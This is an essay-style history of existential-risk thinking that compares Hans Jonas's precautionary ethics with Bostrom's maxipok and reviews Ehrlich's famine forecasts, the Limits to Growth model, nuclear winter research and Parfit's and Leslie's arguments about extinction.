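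Hans Jonas based the duty to keep humanity in existence on the philosophy of biology. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) traces the argument to his earlier work on metabolism. A stone stays as it is without doing anything, whereas an organism has to keep replacing its own matter or die. Jonas took this to mean that purposes exist in nature and not only in human minds, and that every living thing prefers existence to non-existence. He held that a world with purposes in it is better than one without. He gave human beings a special place because only they can take responsibility for other things. If they vanished, responsibility would vanish with them, so he concluded that their first duty is to ensure that beings capable of responsibility continue to exist.

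Each step is open to doubt. The fact that organisms, including parasites such as tapeworms, strive to live doesn't make it good that they do. Striving would also go on without humans, and many species would do better. The argument must then rest on the value of human responsibility, but if no one were left with the power to wreck the biosphere, it is unclear who would be worse off without people able to refrain from wrecking it. Jonas knew that he had not proved his case. In an essay from the 1980s, he admitted that his argument could only offer thoughtful people a reasoned choice, and that he had nothing better.

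Jonas differs most sharply from the founders of existential-risk studies on whether the duty to keep humanity in existence depends on human welfare. In 1972 he wrote that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness persistently outweighed happiness, and immorality outweighed morality. The founders mostly followed the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 reasoned from how much good the future might contain. This reasoning implies that extinction would be better if the future held more misery than happiness. Bostrom accepted this in 2002, when he wrote that his definition assumed that being alive is not worse than not existing, and that if Schopenhauer had been right about life, collective suicide would be no disaster. Jonas's duty is more secure than theirs, because no discovery about human welfare could cancel it, but it is harder to justify to anyone who thinks that suffering counts.

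### Against technological utopia

Jonas thought that modern technology had a "utopian" drift even when nobody was trying to build a utopia, because its effects are so large that engineers and politicians end up choosing between whole futures for the planet and the species. He thought such choices need supreme wisdom, which people don't have. He was especially wary of plans to remake human beings, such as slowing ageing or designing later generations genetically, and asked who would choose the model and by what standard.

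Jonas's main opponent in the book was the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who hoped that machines would free people from drudgery until work and hobby became the same thing. The Claremont Review of Books describes two of Jonas's objections. The first was that raising the whole world to the living standards of rich countries would use up the fossil fuels, and that the waste heat from nuclear power would then upset the climate. This reasoning resembles that of the 1970s resource forecasters and depends on similar assumptions about energy. His second objection was moral and doesn't depend on those assumptions. In Bloch's world, he wrote, people would know that nothing they did really mattered, since they could put it off or do it badly and no one would suffer, and so they would lose their dignity.

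The founders of existential-risk studies disagreed with Jonas about changing human nature. For Bostrom, and for transhumanists generally, becoming more than human is a large part of what makes the future worth protecting. Jonas would have been relieved if humanity kept its present nature forever.

Jonas and Bostrom come closer in their politics, which is uncomfortable for both. Jonas complained that elected governments answer only to present interests and that "the non-existent has no lobby". He considered whether a benign tyranny, or even a noble lie like the one in Plato's *Republic*, might be necessary to impose restraint. Richard Wolin, a historian of ideas, pointed out these passages, and other critics accused Jonas of eco-authoritarianism. Dinneen defends him by reading the passages as another use of the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas described the tyranny so that people would change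 their habits in time to avoid it. Dinneen may be right, but a reader can't easily tell such a warning from a recommendation. Bostrom was blunter, arguing in 2002 that if a country refused to regulate a technology that could destroy the biosphere, others should be ready to attack it first. He also wanted more surveillance, provided that citizens could monitor the people carrying it out.

### Jonas and maxipok on the same gamble

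Suppose that a new technology has a 99 per cent chance of bringing vast benefits and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that humanity faces no other danger. Jonas would refuse it, because he held that no improvement can justify risking humanity's existence. A follower of maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential disaster, would also refuse it, because the technology would lower that chance from 100 per cent to 99. The size of the benefits makes no difference to either of them. Someone who maximises expected value, however, would accept the technology if it made the future even 2 per cent better, since 0.99 × 1.02 is slightly more than 1.

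This agreement between Jonas and maxipok holds if refusing the technology only delays its benefits until people can get them by a safer route. But if refusing means that humanity never develops any further, the refusal is itself an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition. The chance of an okay outcome is then zero without the technology and 99 per cent with it, so following maxipok would mean taking the gamble, which Jonas would still refuse.

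Suppose humanity also faces a separate 10 per cent risk of extinction, which the technology would cut to 2 per cent. Without the technology, the chance of survival is 90 per cent. With it, humanity has to survive both the technology and the remaining 2 per cent risk, so the chance is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97 per cent. Maxipok therefore favours accepting the technology.

| Situation | Chance of an okay outcome if people refuse | If they accept | Maxipok | Jonas |
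|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits also available later by a safer route | 100% | 99% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refusal ends progress for good | 0% | 99% | Accept | Refuse |
| Technology cuts another extinction risk from 10% to 2% | 90% | 97% | Accept | Depends on the reading |

Jonas's answer to the last case depends on which of his statements takes priority. His ban on staking humanity has no exceptions and, read literally, requires refusal. But in the passage on the statesman he allowed people to stake everything to avert the greatest evil, and extinction is surely that. Humanity is also already at risk whatever anyone decides, so refusing would not remove the risk. The permissive reading seems better, because on the literal reading people would have to accept a greater danger to humanity to obey a rule meant to protect it.

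Even then, Jonas and Bostrom would often disagree in practice. Jonas would first ask whether people could reduce the other danger by giving something up. He would also distrust the figure of 2 per cent, which is a forecast of benefit, more than the figure of 1 per cent, which is a forecast of harm. Bostrom argued in 2002 that getting superintelligence early was desirable, because it could help with other threats such as nanotechnology, and that its own dangers were ones people "will have to face at some point no matter what". If that is right, refusing the technology only postpones the gamble. Jonas called for voluntary restraint, so he had to believe that people can give up a technology for good. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to completely ban anything with large commercial potential. Much of their disagreement is about whether such restraint is possible, and it would remain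 even if they agreed on the ethics.

### Whether the rule forbids everything

Jonas held that people must never stake humanity's existence. Critics of precaution can object that if a mere possibility of extinction counts as a stake, people may neither act nor refrain from acting, since it is possible to imagine almost any choice leading to extinction. A vaccine programme might breed a worse virus, but stopping it might let a plague spread. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this case against strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Bostrom had complained more briefly in 2002 that such versions easily become simplistic.

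A defender of Jonas can reply that he banned gambling with humanity for the sake of gain, and that living with an asteroid risk nobody created is not such a gamble. Jonas did not recommend passivity either, since he described the new ethics as one of preservation and prevention, which would include building a defence against asteroids. His exception for averting the greatest evil covers cases where the defence is itself dangerous.

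Another reply is that only credible dangers should count. This is sensible, but Jonas made it difficult to apply. He held that for finding moral principles, a disaster need only be possible, and he never stated how probable it must be before a government has to act. Adding a threshold requires estimates of probability, which he had hoped to do without.

So the objection fails against Jonas's rule as a ban on reckless improvement, but it succeeds where every option carries some risk of extinction. Maxipok provides a way to choose in those cases, which Jonas's rule does not. That advantage is smaller than it looks because the percentages in the examples above are invented, and real ones for a new technology would come from the same sort of judgement as Compton's three in a million.

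### Whether the founders knew this work

In 2002, Bostrom didn't cite Anders, Jaspers or Jonas, even in his remarks on fear, permanent tyranny and why maxipok differs from maximin, where they would have been most useful to him. He may still have heard of them, and the omission doesn't show what Leslie or Ord had read.

Historians of the subject haven't shown that the founders of existential-risk studies learned from the three German philosophers. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* summarises the Oxford researcher's history of the idea of human extinction. Its account of growing moral concern goes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 called failing to prevent extinction the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view, to the astronomer Ernst Öpik in 1973 and the economist Robert Heilbroner in 1974. It names none of the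 three Germans, though the summary may have left them out. Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) does discuss Anders and Jonas, but as earlier thinkers on the subject rather than as demonstrated influences on the founders.

Language partly explains why the founders of existential-risk studies neglected these philosophers. *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True* (Costello, 2014) describes Anders as little known in the English-speaking world, and his main work long had no English translation. Language explains less of the neglect of Jaspers, whose book was available in English from 1961, and none of the neglect of Jonas, who gave his 1972 lecture in English. A more likely reason is that the founders came from analytic philosophy, physics and computing, where few people read Heidegger's students.

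Jonas could still have influenced existential-risk studies indirectly, through the precautionary principle. Dinneen reports that Jonas is generally thought to have laid the principle's theoretical foundation, although he never used the term, and Bostrom cites a handbook on the principle in a footnote. But West German officials had adopted precaution as a principle of environmental policy in the early 1970s, before Jonas's book, and Bostrom mentioned the principle mainly to reject its stronger forms.

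These philosophers' ideas closely resemble those of existential-risk studies in places, but there is no good evidence of influence. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, Anders distinguished the nuclear end from religious and communist visions in which a better world follows the catastrophe, and Moynihan separates extinction from apocalypse on much the same grounds. But anyone who thought seriously about hydrogen bombs could arrive at the idea that humanity might end for no purpose and with nothing to follow. Russell and Einstein had come close to it in 1955, a year before Anders's 1956 book.

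## 1968–1990: The forecasts of famine and resource exhaustion, and how they turned out

Jonas wanted people to give more weight to forecasts of doom than to forecasts of bliss. In the decade before he published that rule, two American books brought forecasts of doom to millions of readers. In one, Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, predicted mass famine within ten years. In the other, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model to argue that growth would end in collapse within a hundred years. Ehrlich's predictions were mostly unconditional and the modellers' were mostly conditional, so the same evidence doesn't settle both, though critics often group them together.

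### The argument of *The Population Bomb*

According to *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968), the world's population had once taken about a thousand years to double. Later doublings took 200 years and then 80, and at the 1968 growth rate the next would take 37. Ehrlich attributed this acceleration mainly to medicine and insecticides that rich countries had exported to poor ones, which lowered death rates. In Ceylon, where DDT spraying brought malaria under control, yearly deaths fell from 22 per thousand people in 1945 to 10 in 1954. Ehrlich concluded that either people would choose to have fewer children, or war, disease and famine would push the death rate back up.

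Paul Ehrlich expected famine because food production in poor countries, which had kept pace with population until about 1958, was already falling behind. After bad harvests in 1965 and 1966, there was 2 per cent less food per person in the world, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Ehrlich knew about the new varieties of wheat and rice but thought it was too early to judge them. He therefore opened The Population Bomb (1968) by predicting that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever anyone did. In the revised edition of 1971, he changed the period to the 1970s and 1980s.

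Vox's *The man who bet against humanity — and lost* (2026) attributes to Ehrlich the much-quoted claim that India could never feed 200 million more people. In Ehrlich's book, the claim comes from Raymond Ewell, whom Ehrlich quoted as an expert on India. Ewell couldn't see how India would do it by 1980, but thought it might by 1990 or 2000. Ehrlich agreed, and added that he had met nobody familiar with the situation who expected India to be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever".

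### Scenarios and public statements

The book also contains three scenarios. Ehrlich defined "scenario" almost exactly as Kahn and Wiener had the year before in *The Year 2000*. The similarity is good evidence that environmental forecasters took the method from Cold War strategists, though Ehrlich may have picked up the wording second-hand.

In Ehrlich's first scenario, famine in China leads to a war in Asia, and fallout from five Chinese bombs kills more than 100 million Americans. In the second, years of hunger and revolution end in a general nuclear war in 1980. Fire, radiation and debris in the atmosphere make the northern two-thirds of the Earth uninhabitable, and the last people in the south slowly die out. Ehrlich described this extinction fourteen years before scientists began to calculate the effects of smoke from a nuclear war. In the third scenario, which he called cheerful, the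 United States stops sending food to India and Egypt, as many as half a billion people starve, and the remaining governments start to rebuild in 1985.

Ehrlich told readers that his scenarios were "just possibilities, not predictions", but added that they showed the kinds of disaster that would occur. He then challenged readers to invent a more hopeful story than the third. A set of scenarios fails when the future falls outside its whole range, not when particular details don't happen. Ehrlich's set failed by this standard, because the 1970s and 1980s were far better than the best future he could construct.

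Readers ignored Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* at first, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. Then, in February 1970, Johnny Carson gave Ehrlich an hour on *The Tonight Show*, and he went back more than twenty times. The Conversation reports twenty reprints by 1971 and sales of over two million. Ehrlich's critics have collected what he said and wrote elsewhere in these years, and the numbers are more extreme than most of those in the book. Most of the examples here come from lists in the Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026), RealClearMarkets and The Free Press' *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World*.

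| Claim attributed to Ehrlich | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The United States will ration food | 1980 | It did not |
| American life expectancy will fall to 42 | 1980 | It was about 74 |
| World population will fall to about 1.5 billion | 1985 | It was almost 5 billion |
| The planet will no longer be able to support humanity | 1985 | It still could |
| Famine will kill 65 million Americans | 1989 | There was no famine |
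| England will not exist (offered as an even-money bet) | 2000 | It exists |

These lists need some care. The Los Angeles Times dates Ehrlich's remark about England to 1971 and RealClearMarkets to 1970, and the critics also disagree about when he made the claim about 1.5 billion people. The life expectancy of 42 seems to come from "Eco-Catastrophe!", an imaginary history he wrote for the magazine *Ramparts* in 1969, in which government officials announce the figure. Quoting it as a forecast is unfair, or at least careless. But Ehrlich made the bet on England in his own voice, and he said in a 1970 CBS broadcast that the end would come within fifteen years.

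### What happened to food and population

Ehrlich was nearly right about world population, which doubled from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011, taking 43 years instead of the 37 he expected. But he was wrong about food. He had quoted a forecast that India's grain harvest, then about 95 million tons, would barely rise for two or three years. It reached about 108 million tons in 1970–71 as farmers adopted the new varieties. By 1980 India had nearly 700 million people, and the predicted mass famine had not happened.

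The death toll depends on who counts as having starved. Famines struck Bangladesh in 1974 and Ethiopia in the mid-1980s, among other places, but they killed hundreds of thousands or low millions of people. Many more died of long-term hunger and the diseases that go with it. In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) thought that malnutrition might already be causing 10 to 20 million deaths a year, directly or indirectly. At the upper figure, 200 million people would die in a decade even if nothing got worse, and a determined defender of Ehrlich could claim that his forecast came true.

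That defence doesn't work, because Ehrlich forecast that things would get worse. He called the toll at the time a "mere handful" compared with what was coming, and wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The rate instead fell from 12 deaths per thousand people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*. Daily calories per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s. The obituary also says undernourishment in developing countries fell from 37 per cent around 1970 to 8.2 per cent in 2024. That comparison overstates the fall, because 8.2 per cent is the United Nations' figure for the whole world, including rich countries, but the fall is large by any measure.

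### World3 and the standard run

The second book came from the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, officials and businessmen that the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei brought together in 1968. The club commissioned a study from a team at MIT under Dennis Meadows. The team's model, World3, built on an earlier one by the engineer Jay Forrester and tracked five global quantities: population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution.

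Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. People have children who later have children, and factories make the machines for more factories, so population and capital both grow by a percentage each year. Other loops hold growth back. If population outruns food, each person has less to eat and more people die. As industry uses up the best ores, it needs more capital to extract each ton and has less left to invest. Many of these effects arrive late. The team calculated that if farmers had started phasing out DDT in 1970, the amount in fish would still have risen for more than ten years. Because of such delays, a fast-growing system can pass a limit before anyone reacts, and slower growth would leave more time to react.

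In the standard run, Meadows and colleagues assumed that people would keep behaving as they had since 1900, and that the world had enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Industry grows until the easily mined resources are gone. Mining then takes so much capital that industry can't replace its worn-out machines, and output collapses. Farming and medicine depend on industry for fertiliser, fuel and equipment, so they fail too. Population keeps rising at first because so many people are young, then falls as hunger and disease spread. The team next simulated various remedies, most of them starting in 1975.

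| Change to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Resources doubled | Pollution |
| Resources doubled, with recycling | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| The same, with farm yields also doubled | Pollution |
| The same, with perfect birth control in place of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution at once |

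Growth ended before 2100 in every run, largely because of how the team represented technology. Two economists from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, told Congress in 1973 that the team had biased its results by letting population, capital and pollution grow exponentially while technology improved, if at all, only in steps. A single doubling of yields can't keep up with a population that keeps doubling, but yields that rise every year might, at least for a long time. Pollution stops growth in several runs, yet the team admitted that it had almost no data on how pollution affects life expectancy and had used its best guess.

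### "If the present growth trends continue unchanged"

Meadows and colleagues concluded that if trends in population, industry, pollution, food and resource use continued "unchanged", growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, most likely followed by a sudden decline. They also concluded that people could avoid this by deliberately levelling off growth, and could then meet everyone's basic needs. They insisted that none of their computer runs was a prediction, and that even the timing of the collapse had no exact meaning.

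Civilisation's survival past the year 2000 does not refute the book, because its hundred-year forecast runs until 2072. In the Club of Rome's short summary of the book, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), growth lasts until not much beyond 2100, "if that long". The forecast also depended on trends continuing unchanged, and the growth rate of world population has since more than halved. Researchers have compared the book's model runs with real data, but still disagree about what the comparison shows.

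The conditional wording is only a partial defence of the book, because the team also wrote that the basic behaviour of the world system is growth followed by collapse, and that this held under "any number of technological changes". The runs in the table don't support this much bolder claim, because they cover only a few one-off improvements.

In one of the book's conditional forecasts, the team warned of a desperate shortage of farmland before 2000 if population kept growing at the same rate and each person still needed 0.4 hectares. By 2000, farmers were feeding six billion people on about 0.25 hectares each. The land needed per person had fallen, so the forecast's condition wasn't met and the warning wasn't refuted. But if the team expected readers to treat 0.4 hectares as a fair guide to the next thirty years, it was plainly wrong.

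### The reserve index and the wager

A table of nineteen fuels and metals did the most damage to the book's reputation. The usual estimate of how long a resource will last is its known reserves divided by annual use, which gave 36 years for copper. The team correctly objected that use was growing, and calculated a second figure to allow for this.

Suppose that the world uses C tons this year and that use grows at a steady rate r. Over the next T years it will use C(e^(rT) − 1)/r tons in all. If the reserves would last s years at this year's rate, they amount to sC tons. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives:

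years left = ln(rs + 1) / r

Copper reserves would have lasted 36 years at a constant rate of use. With use growing by 4.6 per cent a year, the formula gives ln(0.046 × 36 + 1) / 0.046, or about 21 years, so copper would have run out in about 1991. Five times the reserves would have lasted only 48 years, until about 2018, because even a large discovery helps little when use keeps growing exponentially.

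The arithmetic is right, but "known reserves" means only the ore that companies have found and can mine at a profit at current prices. Companies have little reason to look for ore they won't need for fifty years, and when the price rises, poorer deposits become worth mining and are added to the reserves. Since 1970 miners have dug up roughly twice the 308 million tons in the table, yet known reserves are now about three times as large as they were then. Copper use also grew more slowly than the team assumed, at around 2 per cent a year in the two decades after 1970, but that alone would have delayed exhaustion only to about 1997. The main error was treating the reserves as fixed.

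As the book's defenders point out, the table was not a forecast and World3 didn't use it. The model had a single general resource with a 250-year supply, and the team warned that real availability depends on prices, technology and substitutes. But readers had reason to take the table as a forecast. The team called the second figure the "probable lifetime" of each resource if growth continued, and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at that rate. The table also contained the book's only figures for specific materials.

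In 1980 the cornucopian economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. Reason recounts that the price fell by more than half, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon was right that higher prices lead people to find more of a metal or use something else, but he was lucky with his dates. Even RealClearMarkets, in an attack on Ehrlich, concedes that Ehrlich would have done much better with a bet from 1970 to 1980, when most mineral prices soared. Economists who have rerun the bet over other ten-year periods find that he would often have won. One decade of metal prices is therefore poor evidence about long-run scarcity,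 and it provides no evidence about famine.

### The dispute over "premature"

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93 (Edgy Optimist, *False Prophets of Doom*). The subheading of his *New York Times* obituary described his predictions as "premature", and several writers objected. A *Los Angeles Times* columnist asked which predictions the word could fit, given that people were living longer, there was more food and birth rates were falling.

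The objectors have the better case. A premature forecast comes true late, but hunger and death rates have moved in the opposite direction from Ehrlich's forecast. "Premature" would suit only the vaguer claim that population can't grow forever, which hardly anyone disputes. The United Nations now expects population to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080, mainly because people are having fewer children. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* defends the warnings more mildly, as overstated but "at least plausible at the time". That is fair to the fear of famine in India, just after two terrible harvests. It doesn't excuse Ehrlich's certainty, since he had heard about the new crops and admitted that nobody could yet tell what they would do.

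A second dispute was about the harm done by Ehrlich's advice. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked a tribute in a leading scientific journal for calling him a visionary without mentioning that he had wanted the United States to help India forcibly sterilise men. In the last chapter of his book, Ehrlich had argued that his advice was safe to follow even if he was wrong. This was a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice because a believer who is mistaken loses nothing. If the famines never came, he wrote, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier, thanks to our efforts".

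Ehrlich's wager assumed that acting on his forecast could not do great harm if the forecast was false. It left out the harm that could come from his own proposals, which included compulsory birth control and, in the scenario he liked best, an end to food aid for countries "beyond hope". Governments went on to sterilise millions of people in Asia and Latin America, many by force or under pressure. Ehrlich's share of the responsibility is uncertain, since India's birth-control programme dated from 1951 and its officials were discussing compulsory sterilisation before his book appeared.

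## 1982–1996: Nuclear winter, future generations and humanity as the unit at risk

By the early 1980s, India had escaped the mass famine that Paul Ehrlich had predicted. Ehrlich and Carl Sagan, a Cornell astronomer famous for the television series *Cosmos*, were helping to prepare another forecast of worldwide hunger, this time caused by nuclear war. Their work combined ecologists' concern about food with the older fear of the bomb. In the same years, several writers asked how much worse it would be to kill everyone than to kill nearly everyone.

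### From burning cities to failed harvests

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan estimated the effect with models developed to study volcanic eruptions. They published their results as *Nuclear winter* in *Science* in December 1983.

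Nuclear explosions over cities start huge fires, and burning oil, plastics and timber give off black smoke. Hot air carries the smoke upwards, and the fiercest fires push some of it into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. Soot absorbs sunlight, so the smoke layer warms while the ground below becomes dark and cold. Within a week or two the smoke encircles the Earth.

Even slight cooling can ruin crops. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, recalled that the Tambora eruption of 1815 cooled the world by only about 1°C but brought Europe and America a "year without a summer". He reported that a drop of 12 to 15°C would end wheat and maize growing in the United States, even if a nuclear war left every farm intact. Nuclear tests had caused no such cooling because governments spread them over many years and held them in deserts, coral atolls and other places with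 little to burn.

In many of the wars the team simulated, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenal, could cause months of frost if all of it fell on cities. Sagan concluded that a country might destroy itself with a successful first strike, even if its enemy never fired back. He called this a Doomsday Machine, borrowing Herman Kahn's term, and implied that the superpowers had already built one.

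The model was crude. It tracked smoke moving up and down but not sideways, and treated land and ocean separately, although sea air keeps coasts warmer. Sagan estimated that air circulation might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He left this correction out of his figures as a margin of safety, and also left out some effects that would have made the cold last longer.

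### What Ehrlich brought

Ehrlich was the lead author of a companion paper on the biological effects, which Sagan co-authored. They argued that when farming failed, survivors would turn to wild food just as the cold and dark were destroying it. Plankton would die without light, followed by the fish that depend on them. Tropical species, which are rarely exposed to cold, would suffer badly. Forty biologists who had met in April 1983 concluded that "the possibility of the extinction of Homo sapiens cannot be excluded".

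Both teams presented their work at a conference in Washington that autumn. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported that some 600 people attended, and that Soviet scientists said by satellite that they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. Sagan's cover story for the magazine *Parade*, *The Nuclear Winter* (1983), appeared the day before the conference. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical account of the campaign, pointed out that the first full article in a scientific journal did not appear until 23 December. According to Beard and Torres, Sagan went to the public early to influence politicians.

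Ehrlich brought the ecologist's habit of tracing a disaster through food supplies and ecosystems. He had also become a more careful forecaster. In 1968 he had predicted famine unconditionally, but in 1983 he and his co-authors made famine depend on a nuclear war and called extinction only a possibility. But the extinction claim rested on how cold, radiation, ultraviolet light and disease might combine, not on a model's results, and Sagan admitted that nobody had tested such a combination even in an aquarium.

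### How the estimates changed

Models that included winds and oceans soon gave milder results. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the aftermath of a nuclear war would resemble autumn more than winter. They considered the chance of extinction vanishingly small but still expected mass starvation.

In 1990 the original team, Turco, Toon and colleagues, published a reappraisal, *Climate and Smoke*. They estimated that a full-scale war in summer would cool land in the northern mid-latitudes by 10 to 20°C on average, and some places by as much as 35°C. They had found errors in both directions. Estimates of some fuels, such as building timber, had fallen to between a third and a half of the earliest figures. But each ton of fuel would produce five or six times as much soot as the team had assumed, and rain would quickly remove only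 10 to 25 per cent of that soot, rather than 25 to 50 per cent of the smoke.

Turco and his colleagues called the net change relatively minor. That is reasonable for the famine forecast, since cooling of 10 to 20°C is still enough to destroy most northern harvests. But many places would stay above freezing after a July drop of that size, so the change mattered more for the picture of a frozen continent that the public remembered from 1983.

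Interest in nuclear winter faded with the Cold War and revived in 2007, when researchers began to model smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. Many now use two standard cases, in which 5 million or 150 million tonnes of soot reach the upper atmosphere. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, reports a University of Exeter study of the smaller case, which found that the Northern Hemisphere would cool by about 1°C in the first year, and parts of Russia by up to 5°C, with disruption lasting about six years. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) used earlier simulations of both cases to estimate skin cancer deaths, and found thousands of extra deaths even in the smaller case.

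These studies assume an amount of soot, and the main dispute is about that amount. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, found large gaps in what scientists know about how modern cities burn, how high the smoke rises and how fast rain removes it. It also noted that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than today's stockpiles would supply. Its own largest proposed scenario has 2,000 warheads. The committee did no modelling and did not estimate the cooling.

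Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole world. Those at universities and civilian agencies tend to think a war would put it there, while those at the American weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos simulated an urban fire and found that very little soot reached the stratosphere. Critics replied that the team had chosen a district with too little fuel. Ross attributes much of the disagreement to the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons. He may be right about their motives, but only better evidence on fires can settle how much soot would reach the stratosphere. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

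Even the larger case would probably not cause extinction. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that 150 million tonnes of soot could lead to more than five billion deaths, leaving a few billion people alive. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a Stanford announcement of a lecture by Toon, warns that deaths could approach the planet's population. Toby Ord concluded in *The Precipice* that nuclear winter was unlikely to kill everyone, and that New Zealand would probably keep most of its technology and institutions. On present evidence, nuclear winter is mainly a global catastrophic risk, and would be existential only if the survivors could never rebuild.

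### The value of people not yet born

The moral argument doesn't depend on the nuclear winter hypothesis, and one version came before it. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982), a writer for *The New Yorker*, feared that nuclear war would make the planet uninhabitable by destroying the ozone layer, a theory that has not held up. But he also distinguished two losses in extinction, the deaths of everyone alive and the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Because civilisation is only a few thousand years old, he called extinction "a death in the cradle" (quoted in The New York Review of Books' review of Ord's book).

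Schell argued that people should treat even a small chance of extinction as if it were a certainty, because the stake is in effect infinite, and a fraction of infinity is still infinite. But by the same reasoning, a one-in-a-billion chance is as bad as a one-in-two chance, so people would have no reason to reduce the second to the first. Hans Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity has a similar problem when every option carries some risk.

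Sagan used a finite number, in reply to people who said that killing everyone was only about ten times worse than killing several hundred million. He assumed that a successful species lasts about ten million years, that people live for about a hundred, and that the population stays constant. He didn't state the population, but his total implies about five billion, slightly more than were alive in 1983:

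future lives = population × years ÷ lifespan = 5 billion × 10 million ÷ 100 = 500 trillion

Sagan concluded that extinction would be a million times worse than a smaller nuclear war, because 500 trillion lives is a million times the 500 million that such a war might kill. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then be as bad as the certainty of such a war. Bostrom later reasoned in the same way, but replaced Sagan's static population on Earth with far larger numbers of people in space.

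The total depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 50 trillion if humanity lasts only one million years, as a typical mammal species does. Sagan also assumed that nothing else would end the species first. The New York Review of Books supposes, for the sake of argument, that humanity faces a one-in-six chance of extinction every century, which is Ord's estimate for the present century. At that level of risk, humanity could expect to last about six more centuries, and Sagan's formula gives only 30 billion future lives. Avoiding one nuclear war is worth a million times more than the lives it would take only if people also make the rest of the future safe.

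Sagan offered the number in case anyone insisted on measuring extinction, but he didn't think it captured everything. He also mentioned culture, science and the efforts of past generations, whose lives matter partly because of what they left to their descendants.

Derek Parfit gave the question its best-known form at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. In 1984 the first war would have killed more than 4.7 billion people, and the second about 48 million more. Parfit guessed that most people would therefore see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because the Earth may stay habitable for at least another billion years and the survivors of the first war could start again.

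Stefan Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess in 2019, using a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people. Only about a quarter of participants thought the step from there to extinction was the greater difference. About three-quarters did when told that humanity, if it survived, would have an extremely good future. Many people may therefore disagree with Parfit because they don't think about the long future or don't expect it to be good, rather than because they think it is worth nothing.

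Some philosophers deny that the lost future lives count. Beard and Torres quote Jan Narveson's remark that utilitarians favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people". On this view, people who are never born lose nothing, so the second war is worse mainly because it kills another 48 million. Parfit answered this in part with an example about resource depletion. If a country uses up its resources, it also changes who meets whom and has children, so different people are born two centuries later. Conservation would not have made those people better off, since they would not have existed, yet depletion still seems wrong. The example shows that an act can be wrong without making any particular person worse off, but not that it would be bad if nobody were born at all.

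Parfit's comparison also assumes that the surviving 1 per cent could recover. If they couldn't, the war that killed 99 per cent would already have destroyed most of what Parfit wanted to save, and would also be an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense. Ord, who studied under Parfit and calls him his mentor, is a direct link between this argument and existential-risk studies.

### Leslie's survey of threats

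John Leslie, a philosopher in Canada, brought the science, the probabilities and the ethics together in *The End of the World* (1996). He began with well-known dangers, including nuclear and biological war, ozone loss, global warming, pollution and disease. He then added asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, intelligent computers and physics experiments that might destroy space itself. He also listed philosophical doctrines, since someone who believes that only the reduction of suffering matters, for example, might welcome extinction.

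Leslie put the chance of extinction within the next five centuries at about 30 per cent, which is equivalent to a constant risk of about 7 per cent in each century. This was a subjective probability, and he didn't reach it by adding up the threats on his list.

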